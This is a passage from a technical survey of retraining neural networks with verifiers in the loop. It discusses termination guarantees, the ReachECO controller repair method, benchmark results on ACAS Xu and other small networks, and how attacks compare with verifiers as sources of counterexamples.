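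Because of the tolerance, the final network may still violate its property by up to t. In the convex case, Mutapcic and Boyd can remove the remaining violation by mixing the loop's answer, in the right proportion, with a design that satisfies all the constraints with a margin. The mixture satisfies every constraint, and they can bound how much performance it loses. There is no such guarantee for mixing the weights of two networks.

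Jiang and colleagues require a margin slightly larger than the tolerance, and this remedy does carry over. A network that misses the larger margin by no more than the tolerance still satisfies the original property. Margin and tolerance therefore serve the same purpose, which is to create a gap between what retraining must achieve and what the verifier checks. With such a gap, the counting argument over weights also works with an early-exit verifier.

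The smaller bound applies, and for networks this is nearly always the bound over inputs. A network with five inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output has 2,901 weights and biases. If the ratio of G to t is again 100 and R is 1, the bound over weights is 201²⁹⁰¹, a number with more than 6,600 digits.

Mutapcic and Boyd report that the actual number of rounds is typically "vastly smaller" than their bound. Their design for 40 antennas with uncertain positions met a tolerance of 0.0001 after 20 rounds and was already very good after ten. These problems are convex and have exact optimisation steps, so they show how loose the bound can be, but not how many rounds a neural network needs.

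Both arguments assume that the loop keeps every counterexample it finds. If it drops one, the same counterexample can recur. Mutapcic and Boyd tried a version that kept at most 250 constraints in a problem with 50 unknowns. It converged more slowly and erratically but still reached the optimum. Their proof as written does not cover this version, but they say it can be extended.

### Finite search spaces

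Program synthesis over finitely many inputs stops without a margin or a tolerance, because the loop eventually runs out of new counterexamples. The loop must also stop if there are finitely many candidate programs, since each counterexample permanently rules out at least the current candidate. *Are There Good Mistakes?* gives this second case as the standard guarantee that the loop ends with a correct program, assuming the candidates include one.

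A network on a computer also has finitely many possible inputs and parameter settings. Five inputs stored in 8 bits each can take 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations of values. The 2,901 weights and biases of the network above, at 32 bits each, have 2⁹²⁸³² possible settings. Finiteness helps in practice only if the space is small or each counterexample eliminates a large part of it.

Jha and Seshia's finding that minimal counterexamples add no power matters for infinite spaces of programs, where the loop may never end. In one of their examples, the loop must find the square with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) on the integer grid, among all possible rectangles. The first guess accepts every point. If the verifier always returns the wrongly accepted point nearest the origin, the loop can identify the square from the four answers (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0).

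A verifier that returns arbitrary wrong points could return distant ones instead of the nearest. But the synthesis program can find the nearest wrong point itself by going through the points in order. For each point, it submits a candidate that accepts only that point, and the verifier's answer shows whether the point is wrong. The proof uses this method, which requires many extra queries.

The same trick can make an early-exit verifier more useful for networks. After the verifier returns an input that violates the property by v, the training loop uses it to check whether any input violates the property by more than 2v. If the verifier finds one, that input replaces the first, and the loop repeats the query with the new, larger violation. If the verifier proves there is none, the last counterexample has at least half the worst violation, which is enough for the convergence argument of the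 previous section. Each round now needs several verifier calls, each of which may be slow.

Jha and Seshia also studied *history-bounded* counterexamples, which must be smaller, in some chosen ordering, than a correct example the loop has already seen. The idea comes from debugging, where a fault is easier to locate when the failure is close to a success. The restriction lets the loop learn some things it otherwise couldn't, but prevents it from learning others.

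Suppose the target is the set of all whole numbers below some unknown limit. Every wrongly accepted number is larger than every correct one, so a history-bounded verifier never returns anything and the loop cannot find the limit. With ordinary counterexamples, the loop can raise its guess by one each time until the verifier returns a counterexample, then lower it by one. There is also a family of sets for which only the history-bounded version succeeds, because the verifier's record of earlier correct examples carries information that arbitrary counterexamples lack. So counterexamples near correct examples are not better in general.

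### A repair method with a termination theorem

ReachECO, the cell-patching method of Kresse and colleagues, stops because its search space is finite. It repairs controllers that read the state of a physical system, such as a car's speed and its distance to the car in front, and choose an action at regular intervals. Kresse and colleagues use networks that coarsely round their inputs and are exactly equivalent to Boolean circuits, so gradient training can produce controllers with one fixed action per cell.

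The method works as follows:

1. A verifier computes, step by step, boxes that enclose all the states the system could reach.
2. If a box leads into an unsafe state, the method looks for other actions that keep the system safe from there on.
3. If it finds none, it moves one step back in time and looks for an action that works for one step longer. A car may already be going too fast to brake, in which case the mistake happened earlier.
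4. Each successful search becomes a constraint on the actions in certain cells. A solver then picks one action per cell so that all the constraints hold, preferably staying close to the original controller. If constraints conflict, the method traces some of them further back.
5. Verification resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

As it runs, the method can record states from which it has shown that every action it may use leads to a later violation. It adds states to this *losing set* but never removes them.

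The termination theorem assumes finitely many cells, replacement actions and time steps, a finite description of the set of starting states, and a solver that finds a joint choice of actions whenever one exists. The procedure then ends by returning either a certified controller or "unknown". It never discards a constraint that it has traced back to the starting time, and it returns "unknown" only when it finds no safe continuation from the starting time or when such constraints contradict one another.

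The method can return "unknown" even when a safe controller exists, because the boxes may be too loose or the search may not have tried the right actions. A further theorem rules out the second cause when the search tries every action. In that case, if some controller on the same cells is provably safe with the same boxes, the method returns a certified one. Kresse and colleagues call such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational". In their car-following task, the largest set of starting states required looking 11 or more steps ahead, which was infeasible even with 11 candidate actions. They had to restrict the search to full braking unless they supplied the losing set in advance.

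With these restrictions, the method worked well on small systems. It certified all five car-following controllers for unlimited time, because the set of reachable states eventually stopped growing. It also certified three spacecraft-docking controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each, one of them without any changes. A steering controller took 42 seconds and required changes to 39 cells. That controller had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, so the changes may have corrected rare failures or only compensated for loose boxes.

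Kresse and colleagues also built two ordinary retraining loops for the car-following task, using different verifiers and kinds of network, and gave them the exact losing set. Neither loop is guaranteed to terminate, but both stopped with a certificate for all five controllers. ReachECO took 2 seconds on average, compared with 25 seconds and about half an hour for the two loops. By their measure, it changed 8% of the controller's behaviour, compared with 97% and 48%. Another method, which knew only the unsafe states and used no verifier, produced no controller that was safe in all simulated runs after 200,000 further training steps.

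### Stopping without a repair

A loop can also stop because no repair exists. Suppose the one-weight model f(x) = θ − x must keep its output between 0 and 1/2 for all inputs from 0 to 1. Its output always varies by 1 over that interval, so no θ will do. The first worst-case counterexample, x = 1, requires θ to be at least 1. The next one, x = 0, requires it to be at most 1/2. The removal step now has no solution, and two inputs have proved that this architecture cannot satisfy the property. (If the removal step also demands a margin, the same outcome proves only that no repair with that margin exists.)

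If no repair exists, an ideal loop with a worst-case verifier eventually detects this, provided the weights and inputs range over closed, bounded sets and g is continuous. If the loop ran forever, a subsequence of its weights would converge, and by the argument in the previous section the limit would satisfy the property everywhere, so a repair would exist. An early-exit verifier does not give this guarantee. If θ may not exceed 0.8 in the original one-weight problem, no repair exists, but the unhelpful verifier can still keep the loop running forever with θ below 1/2.

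Gradient training cannot detect when no repair exists. If it fails to correct the recorded inputs, the cause may be an impossible specification, a network that is too small, or a poor starting point. There is also no practical way to test beforehand whether a repair exists, because Wurm classifies this question as computationally hard.

The packing bounds also no longer hold after a failed removal step, because they assume that retraining has reached the margin at every recorded input. The loop can guard against this by evaluating the network on the whole pool after each removal step, which takes little compute, and reporting failure if any input falls short of the margin. With this check, the loop makes finitely many searches as long as the limit on steepness holds.

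The bounds limit the number of rounds, not the time each one takes, and a single call to a complete verifier can take longer than the user is willing to wait. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown" without an input to train on, the loop has not proved the property and has no way to continue.

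## Benchmark experiments with complete verifiers

On a small network, a complete verifier often finishes within minutes or hours, so the loop can run until the verifier produces a proof. Researchers have tried this on networks that steer aircraft, recognise small images, advise robots and replace parts of databases. Most of these runs succeeded, though the number of rounds and the loss of accuracy varied widely.

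### The aircraft networks

The most common benchmark is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each for a different kind of encounter. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds, and computes a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (stay on course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and about 13,300 weights and biases.

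Verification researchers have written ten safety properties for these networks. Most repair experiments use the second, φ₂. Under φ₂, when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the highest score, which would make staying on course the least recommended action. In experiments by Boetius and colleagues, 34 of the 45 networks violate φ₂.

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) ran the loop on 33 networks with φ₂ and on three cases with other properties. The tool searches for counterexamples with an attack, retrains with a penalty on those it has recorded, and calls the verifier ERAN once the attack finds no more counterexamples. With a limit of three hours per case, it produced 28 repaired networks with a proof, all for φ₂. Of the other eight cases, six ran out of time, and ERAN returned "unknown" for two.

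The networks in these eight failures can be repaired. Two years later, Boetius and colleagues used the same removal step and time limit to repair all 34 networks that violate φ₂. They credit improvements in how the tool works with the verifier. They used an early-exit verifier for this result; with the slower worst-case search, they repaired 28. The failed repairs in their experiments, on these and other networks, came from timeouts or from removal steps that did not correct the recorded inputs. They saw no runs with exceedingly many rounds, although endless runs are possible in theory.

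The training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly and used the original network's outputs as the correct answers. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with the original network. The median repaired network chose the same advisory as the original 99.5% of the time. The repairs evidently changed little else, but agreement does not measure whether the unchanged advice was good. Real encounters between aircraft are also not spread uniformly over the possible inputs.

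One repaired network agreed with the original network on only 14.5% of inputs, although its scores had changed by just 0.15 on average. Two advisories probably had nearly equal scores over most of the input space, so a small shift changed which one the network chose. ERAN still proved φ₂ for this network because φ₂ restricts only which advisory ranks last. When Boetius and colleagues repaired the same network again, agreement was again 14.5% with counterexamples from SpecRepair's attack, but 99.5% with counterexamples from the early-exit verifier alone.

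A tool can also have a high success rate but substantially change the networks' outputs. nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, repaired 29 of the 36 cases, one more than SpecRepair, and took a median of 10 seconds instead of 573. But its repaired networks agreed with the originals on only 87.6% of inputs, and their scores differed from the originals' by about 2,000 on average, compared with 0.1 for SpecRepair. A third tool, DL2, which puts the property into the training loss and does not use a verifier, repaired three cases. A fourth, which computes new weights with a verifier, timed out on every case.

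### Several properties at once

Realistic specifications contain many properties, but there is less evidence about them. One of the three other ACAS Xu cases combined five properties, and no tool in the comparison repaired it. Boetius and colleagues did not try that case again.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also tested repair on image recognition, using a classifier of handwritten digits with five hidden layers of 100 units and 97.8% accuracy before repair. Each property required the classifier's answer for one image to stay correct when every pixel changes by up to 0.03. They repaired the classifier for one image at a time, then for groups of 10 and 25.

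| Images protected together | Successful repairs | Median accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 100 | 96.0% |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 93.1% |
| 25 | 3 of 4 | 93.5% |

Losing two points of accuracy to protect a single image would not be worthwhile in practice, but repair does not always cause such a loss. With a different digit network, Boetius and colleagues repaired all 50 groups of 25 images, and the median accuracy stayed at about 97%. They concede that specifications of this size have no practical relevance; they chose the size so that they could run 50 experiments for each verifier.

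On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, SpecRepair succeeded for 88 of 100 single images, and accuracy rose from 58.6% to a median of 69.6%. The gain probably arose because the original network had not finished learning and SpecRepair's removal step also continues the ordinary training. The accuracy after repair is therefore not a clean measure of the accuracy lost to the repair itself. DL2 succeeded for all 100 images, but its median run took more than seven hours, compared with a little over one for SpecRepair.

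Small networks are easier to verify than large ones but can be harder to retrain. With the early-exit verifier, Boetius and colleagues repaired every ACAS Xu network and every group of digits. Their success rate was only 90% for a network with 20 hidden units that predicts whether two particles will collide, and 92% for a database index network with 32 hidden units. In some of these cases, the removal step could not correct all the counterexamples it was given. Each collision network had to satisfy ten robustness properties at once, and 20 units may be too few for some combinations.

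All these networks are tiny by current standards. The digit classifier of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues has about 120,000 weights and biases, nine times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

### How many rounds it takes

Wei and colleagues tested their tool, Ouroboros, on five networks that replace parts of computer systems. Each run had ten minutes, and the verifier was Neurify, which splits the input region when its bounds are too loose. Besides the index, the networks and their properties were:

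- a memory manager that predicts how long a program will need a piece of memory, and may be wrong by at most one category;
- a query estimator that predicts how many rows a database query will return, and must not predict more rows for a narrower query;
- a latency predictor for disk requests, which must not predict a faster response when the queue is longer;
- a Bloom filter, which reports whether an item belongs to a set, and may wrongly say yes for at most 2.5% of other items.

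The experiments compared ordinary training, a plain loop that only adds counterexamples to the training data, and Ouroboros. Unlike the plain loop, Ouroboros collects several counterexamples per round, samples more training points around them, and tests each new network on the old counterexamples before running a full verification.

| Network | Inputs | Ordinary training | Plain loop | Ouroboros | Accuracy, ordinary → verified |
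|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 1 | 34 s | 47 s | 47 s | not compared |
| Memory manager | 13 | 5 s | 175 s | 25 s | 86.0% → 87.6% |
| Query estimator | 4 | 19 s | 114 s | 43 s | 88.9% → 88.0% |
| Latency predictor | 9 | 3 s | 90 s | 47 s | 96.1% → 97.7% |
| Bloom filter | 2 | 1 s | over 600 s | 474 s | 99.9% → 99.5% |

All five runs of Ouroboros ended with a verified network, with little loss of accuracy. But some of the tasks barely test the retraining loop. The main index network satisfied its property after the first training, and the query estimator needed one retraining.

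The index network was also verified but is not yet useful. Its predictions were off by up to 906 positions, within the permitted 1,000. A set of simpler models of about the same size was off by at most 8 and made predictions much faster. Wei and colleagues expect neural networks to do better on keys with many dimensions.

The Bloom filter experiment is the strongest evidence for retraining with a verifier in the loop. The ordinary network scored 99.9% on the usual test data but wrongly classified 56.2% of items outside the set as members, compared with 2.2% for the verified network. The guarantee is weaker than in the other benchmarks, though, because the verifier accepts a network that fails on a small enough share of the input space.

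Wei and colleagues also tested the networks on counterexamples that the verifier had found during training. All the verified networks except the Bloom filter got every counterexample right, while the ordinary networks got between 2% and 23% right. This comparison adds little to the proofs, because the loop had used these counterexamples to guide training.

*Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, 2024) gives the number of rounds for every run. The networks were trained to advise a household robot. Their 28 inputs describe a room and the people and animals in it, and their eight outputs rate how appropriate various actions would be, such as vacuuming or carrying drinks. The training data are human ratings of about 11,000 scenes. The networks had 54 to 100 hidden units, and the complete verifier was Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation solver.

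Unlike repair, their loop trains a new network from random weights in each round. Gurobi first returns up to 50 counterexamples, and the program labels each with the nearest output that the property permits. It then adds up to 20 noisy variants of each that also satisfy the property, discards the old network, and trains the new one on the enlarged data.

They required two properties:

1. When a child is within 0.6 metres, mopping the floor must be the least appropriate action.
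2. Mopping with a person within 0.6 metres must never get a higher rating than mopping with an animal that close. This compares two scenes, so the formula for Gurobi contains two copies of the network.

Zavatteri and colleagues trained networks on two properties, with 15 runs for each, one for every combination of five architectures and three learning rates. All 30 runs ended with a proof, and the paper mentions no time limit. Runs on the first property took 16 to 65 rounds and lasted between 14 minutes and two and a half hours. On the second, 12 runs finished within 11 rounds, while the other three needed 62, 97 and 136. The longest run took more than 14 hours.

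Those three long runs also raised the error on the test data the most, from about 0.06 to 0.105, 0.113 and 0.161. The longest run added 118,480 examples to a training set of 8,840, so by the end the constructed examples outnumbered the human ratings by 13 to 1.

In most other runs the error stayed below 0.07, which Zavatteri and colleagues take as a sign that enforcing the first property reduces accuracy only slightly. This may be too optimistic. Of the 15 certified networks for the first property, 12 ended with an error of 0.066 or 0.067, regardless of architecture and learning rate, as did all five networks trained for the second property at the highest learning rate. Different networks would end up with the same error if they all gave roughly the average ratings whatever the input. Such a network satisfies the second property automatically, because its rating for mopping never changes.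 The study doesn't report the error of a constant prediction, so this remains a suspicion, but the original networks, with errors of about 0.06, may have been only slightly better than one.

The first hand-written property applies to only 2% of the scenes, and the human ratings violate it in three quarters of those. The property may well be more sensible than the ratings, but a network that satisfies it has to disagree with the test data, and this counts as test error. The formula also permits scenes that cannot occur, such as those with a fractional number of people, or with a child nearby in a room with no children. The loop may have spent some of its rounds correcting the network's behaviour on such scenes.

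Training took longer than verification in every run but one. In that run, Gurobi spent 5,772 seconds verifying a property of a network with 100 hidden units, while verifying the same property took less than 40 seconds in runs with the same architecture and other learning rates. Verification time is therefore hard to predict from a network's size alone.

Zavatteri and colleagues also argue that their loop ends with high probability. They reason that a large enough ReLU network can satisfy the property and that, by results from learning theory, a finite number of examples is enough to learn it. The second step is not justified as stated, because such results assume randomly drawn examples and guarantee only a small average error. The verifier's counterexamples are not drawn at random, and it rejects a network for a single violation. Zavatteri and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work.

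### Where an exact method exists

The retraining loop can be compared directly with an exact solution on linear regression models for a database index. Boetius and colleagues compared three methods that treat violations differently. Quadratic programming repaired every repairable model, SpecRepair missed some, and Ouroboros missed more.

Each model is a straight line that covers about a tenth of 190,000 keys, with one property per key. Ouroboros adds the counterexamples to the data and refits the line with the exact least-squares formula, without gradient descent. As in the one-weight model, the result is a compromise, here between a few counterexamples and thousands of ordinary keys. Quadratic programming instead treats the limits as hard constraints.

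SpecRepair penalises violations directly, but it searches for the new line by gradient descent, taking 150 very small steps per training run, so it can stop before it reaches a line that would have passed.

Ouroboros was also allowed five rounds and SpecRepair only two. Since correcting some keys can push others over the limit, a third round might have fixed some of SpecRepair's failures, so its results probably understate the method. The figures for Ouroboros come from a reimplementation of the 2021 version, whose code is not public. They are weak evidence about the 2023 system, which samples additional points around each counterexample.

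The exact method does not work for networks with hidden ReLU units, because checking the two ends of each interval is not enough.

### Guarantees computed at prediction time

In some applications, a network's output should never fall when a certain input rises. A counterexample to this *monotonicity* property is a pair of inputs that violates it, such as two houses that differ only in their number of rooms, where the one with more rooms gets the lower predicted price.

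In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) retrain on such counterexamples, but their guarantee of monotonic predictions comes from a correction that a solver computes for every prediction, not from the retraining.

To price a house with four rooms, the program uses the solver to find the highest price that the network gives to any otherwise identical house with *at most* four rooms, and returns that price. For the same house with five rooms, the solver searches all the same houses and some more, so the returned price cannot be lower. This holds for any function, including a network with random weights.

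During retraining, the solver finds the worst violations above and below each training example. In regression tasks, the method relabels the example and its counterexamples with the average of the network's predictions for them. In classification tasks, the counterexamples get the example's label. After 40 passes, the number of counterexamples on test data had fallen by 62% on average. It fell to zero only in some cases, and even then nobody had verified the network on all other inputs.

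Retraining seems to improve accuracy. On a set of Boston house prices, with the crime rate as the monotonic input, the squared error fell from 14.37 to 11.07 with retraining and correction combined, and to 14.02 with correction alone. On fuel consumption data the error fell from 9.33 to between 8.81 and 9.11, and on two classification tasks accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. The regression gains are no larger than the variation between the three random splits of the data, so the evidence for them is modest.

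The correction is feasible because the solver only has to vary the monotonic inputs of one given example. On the fuel data, the correction added a few seconds per prediction, whereas finding the worst pair anywhere in the input space took 48 minutes for a single monotonic input. The added time grows with the network's size, and the user needs the solver for as long as the network is in use.

A few seconds per prediction would be far too slow inside a database or an operating system. Wei and colleagues reject run-time corrections in general for this kind of reason and prove that the network itself is monotonic. Their verifier bounds the slope of the output with respect to the input that should be monotonic. If the slope cannot be negative anywhere in a region, the output never falls there as that input rises. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the region and tries again. Their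 query estimator and latency predictor passed this check after less than a minute of training and verification, and they need no solver at run time. But these networks have only four and nine inputs, and the method depends on splitting the input space, which gets much harder as the number of inputs grows.

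## Experiments comparing attacks and verifiers as sources of counterexamples

The loop searches for counterexamples in every round, so the choice of search method largely determines how long a repair takes. Ending with a proof requires a verifier in the last round, but the earlier rounds need only a counterexample to train on, which an attack can often find much faster than a verifier.

### How each search finds a failing input

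Each step of a gradient attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The backward pass computes the gradient of the satisfaction function with respect to all input variables, and the attack then changes the input to reduce the function's value. Boetius and colleagues used the basic iterative method (BIM), repeating this descent from ten random starting points.

The attack follows the slope of the satisfaction function, so it cannot move from a point where the function is flat. Suppose the function is g(x) = 0.2 − max(0, x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1. It is negative for every x above 0.7 but flat below 0.5, so an attack that starts at 0 never moves. Ten random starts have a 94% chance of including one above 0.5. With five inputs, and a slope only where all five are in the top quarter of their ranges, ten random starts would have about a 1% chance of including a point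 with a slope.

A branch-and-bound verifier replaces each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the line through (l, 0) and (u, u) lies above the ReLU, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. The verifier works backwards through the layers and combines these lines into one linear function that is never higher than g. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, so this minimum is easy to compute.

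Take g(x) = 0.2 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) on the same interval. Its lowest value is 0.2, so the property holds. A verifier could prove this as follows:

1. It replaces the first ReLU with the line below it, choosing α = 0. The second ReLU has a minus sign, so the verifier uses the line above it, which is 0.25(x + 1). This gives g(x) ≥ −0.05 − 0.25x.
2. The bound is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −0.3, so the proof fails for now.
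3. The verifier runs the network at x = 1. The true value is 0.7, so this counterexample is spurious. If the value had been negative, the search would have ended with a real counterexample.
4. The verifier splits the interval at 0. On the left half both ReLUs are off, and g is exactly 0.2. On the right half the first ReLU equals x and the second is at most 0.5x, so g is at least 0.2 + 0.5x. Both halves pass, which proves the property.

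A better α, 0.25, also raises the bound in step 1 to −0.05 everywhere, but this is still too low to avoid the split.

According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a single bound computation takes about as long as a backward pass, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. Verification is slow because there are so many pieces. An image has too many inputs to split one by one, so verifiers for image networks usually split on whether a ReLU is on or off.

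Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, show that verification effort varies widely between properties. On one CIFAR10 network, α,β-CROWN with a standard rule for choosing which ReLU to split needed a median of 52 branches and 3.9 seconds per property. The means were 63,474 branches and 41 seconds, and 5% of the properties timed out.

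Their own rule uses the spurious counterexample. It measures how far the upper line lies above each ReLU at that point, weights this gap by its effect on the bound, and splits the ReLU with the largest weighted gap. On a deeper network, this reduced the mean number of branches from 1,699 to 8, though the time fell only from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds. On a wider network, the rule did better in most cases but had a worse mean because a few properties needed far more branches.

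A verifier can also examine the pieces in a different order. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that starts with the pieces most likely to contain a counterexample. This helps a loop with an early-exit verifier in every round but the last. In the last round the property holds, so the verifier has to prove it on every piece and the order doesn't matter.

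### The controlled comparison

Boetius and colleagues changed only how the loop searched for counterexamples. Every run used SpecRepair's removal step, and every search returned one counterexample at a time, so the number of counterexamples per round could not affect the results. They used the same verifier, ERAN, for both the early-exit and the worst-case searches. They repaired the networks described in the previous section: the 34 ACAS Xu networks, the MNIST digit classifier for 50 groups of 25 images (with pixel changes of up to 0.03), the collision network for 100 groups of ten inputs (with changes of up to 0.05), and 50 database index networks.

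They also tested two attacks, BIM and SpecRepair's own SpecAttack. In these runs, the early-exit verifier took over once the attack found no more counterexamples. The table gives the share of successful repairs.

| Task | Worst-case | Early-exit | BIM first | SpecAttack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82% | 100% | not reported | 100% |
| Digits | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Collision detection | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% |
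| Database index | 92% | 92% | 94% | 90% |

The worst-case search failed in some cases on the two larger kinds of network because it ran out of time. The small differences in the last two rows come from removal steps that could correct one set of counterexamples but not another. The choice of search also had little effect on the quality of the repaired networks, with median accuracies differing by at most one percentage point on each task.

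Worst-case search more often needed fewer rounds than early-exit search on the ACAS Xu and digit networks, as the theory suggests. But each round took longer, and early-exit search was faster overall in most of these cases. On the small networks, the two rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

BIM did even better on the digits. Repair that tried BIM first was fastest for 70% of the groups, early-exit search alone for 26%, SpecAttack for 2% and worst-case search for none. The remaining 2% were ties. BIM found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier. Its counterexamples could also be worse violations, because BIM keeps moving downhill while an early-exit search stops at the first violation.

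A fast attack does not always make the repair fast. SpecAttack's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it did not help on images. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, it ran about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the whole repair sped up by much less. In some cases it led to more repair rounds, and in others it made the final verifier calls slower. Boetius and colleagues don't know which properties of an attack, besides speed, make it good for repair.

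### Why early exit did no harm

The loop runs forever on the one-weight model f(x) = θ − x only if an early-exit verifier always returns an unhelpful point and the removal step stops exactly at the boundary. SpecRepair's removal step uses a target margin of 0.0001, and ERAN's search has no mechanism that favours the points that would delay the loop most.

Choosing counterexamples at random is much better than choosing the least useful ones. If the verifier picked at random among the remaining counterexamples of the one-weight model, the loop would need about ten rounds on average with that margin, while a worst-case search would need one. Ten searches for any counterexample can easily take less time than one worst-case search.

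Worst-case search takes a lot of computation because in every round it has to prove that no input in the whole set is a worse violation than the one it returns. Early-exit search has to cover the whole set only in the last round, when no violations remain.

This explains the running times better than it explains why the loop always stopped. Even where it applies, the packing bound from the section on stopping conditions allows far more rounds than anyone observed. Boetius and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that a finer classification of verifiers might answer it. Their experiments cover only 234 repair problems with one removal method, so they are good evidence that endless runs are rare in such problems, but not that such runs are impossible.

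### Adversarial training

Adversarial training of image classifiers is the retraining loop with an attack as its only source of inputs. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, give the standard objective, which they take from Madry and colleagues:

The training objective is to choose θ to minimise the average, over training examples (x, y), of the maximum of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

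Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ a change of at most ε to each pixel. The inner maximization finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer minimization finds weights that do well despite that change. In practice, training runs a gradient attack on each batch of images, typically for 20 steps, and updates the weights using the altered images.

The usual procedure attacks the images afresh each time they come up, so it keeps no counterexample pool. It trains on the highest-loss altered images the attack could find, even those the network still classifies correctly. It also tries to reduce violations on average, while the removal step tries to satisfy a constraint for each one.

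If the attack does not find the true maximum, training minimises an underestimate of the worst loss. The network can then reduce its training loss either by becoming more robust or by becoming harder for that attack to search. The flat function above is an example of the second. An attack that starts at 0 finds only the value 0.2, which is well short of a violation, so the training loss does not penalise the violations near x = 1.

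The digit experiments by Boetius and colleagues show that a network can resist the attack used in training and still have counterexamples. The loop retrained each network until BIM found no more counterexamples. The early-exit verifier then often found more, and the network needed several more rounds of repair. SpecRepair's removal step differs from standard adversarial training, but until the verifier ran, the only counterexamples the network had learned from likewise came from a single attack.

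BIM failed more severely on ACAS Xu, where it generally found no counterexamples even though all 34 networks violate φ₂. The table therefore has no repair rate for BIM. A loop that relied on BIM alone would have stopped without retraining the networks. Nobody had trained these networks to resist BIM, so an attack can fail even without such training.

Deshmukh and colleagues compare adversarial training with certified training by measuring the share of test images that α,β-CROWN can verify afterwards. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.08, it verified 65% of images after adversarial training and 78% after certified training. On CIFAR10, at a radius of 0.006, it verified 67% after adversarial training and 1% after certified training. They conclude that the better method depends on the dataset.

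The design does not support this conclusion. On CIFAR10, the adversarial network was trained to withstand changes four times as large as the certified network was, so the result may reflect the radius instead of the method. The MNIST figures are also anomalous, because the certified network's verified share rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. A network that withstands every change of up to 0.08 to an image also withstands every change of up to 0.01, so the true share cannot rise. Bounds normally get looser as the radius grows, so they should not produce a rise either, and with 512 images per radius the jump is far too large to be chance.

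### Attack first, then verify

An attack and a verifier can work together in one loop. α,β-CROWN already combines them when it checks a single network, and with retraining added the procedure is:

1. Attack the current network. If the attack finds a counterexample, add it to the pool, retrain and repeat this step.
2. Once the attack finds nothing, compute bounds over the whole allowed set without splitting it. If they prove the property, stop.
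3. Otherwise, start splitting. Reuse the bounds from step 2 where possible, and attack the smaller pieces too, since counterexamples may be easier to find there. If one turns up, add it to the pool, retrain and return to step 1.
4. Stop with a proof once the bounds are good enough on every piece. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

Running an attack before the verifier saves more time in a retraining loop than in a single check. An attack can save time only if the property fails, which happens in every round of the loop except the last, so a good attack can replace most of the verifier calls.

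Deshmukh and colleagues report a large gain even for single checks. Their system, which does no retraining, took 0.22 seconds per MNIST image when it ran an attack first and 1.21 seconds when it did not. But the attack settled only 40% of the images. If the other 60% took 1.21 seconds each, the average could not fall below 0.73 seconds, a speedup of at most 1.7 times rather than 5.5. Another table gives 0.22 seconds for the same bounding method at a slightly smaller radius, so the slow 1.21-second baseline may account for most of the reported gain.

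The annual competition for neural network verifiers gives a better indication of what each stage contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that performs only steps 1 and 2, without retraining. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also splits the problem into subproblems.

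| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |

SuperSimple, the basic tool, found 85% as many violations as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because SuperSimple has results for 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN for 24, and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. SuperSimple also gave 14 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The much larger gap in proofs still suggests that the computationally intensive splitting stage matters mainly for proofs.

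Another entrant, SobolBox, relied on search alone to report that properties held. It samples the inputs, looks for the extremes of the outputs, and reports that the property holds if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since the true range may be wider. The competition credited the tool with 204 of them and recorded two incorrect results overall. However, the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. They count a claim that a property holds as wrong only if some tool produces a valid counterexample, so they would not detect an error that every tool missed.

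When the attack in the combined procedure finds no counterexample, the last verifier call can prove that none exists in the whole allowed set. If this call times out, the procedure guarantees no more than adversarial training does, however many counterexamples it has removed.

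## Experiments on choosing and weighting counterexamples

After a search returns counterexamples, the removal step requires choosing how many to add, how varied they should be, what target output to assign to each, and how heavily to weight them relative to the original task. Most papers use default choices, so there is less experimental evidence on these questions than on search methods.

### Penalties and their weights

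SpecRepair's removal step adds a penalty to the performance measure J for every counterexample that the network still gets wrong:

> minimise J(θ) + μ Σ max(0, −sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the value of the satisfaction function at counterexample i and μ is the penalty weight. If the property holds there, sᵢ is non-negative and the term is zero. Otherwise the term equals the size of the violation. The program raises μ until every sᵢ is non-negative.

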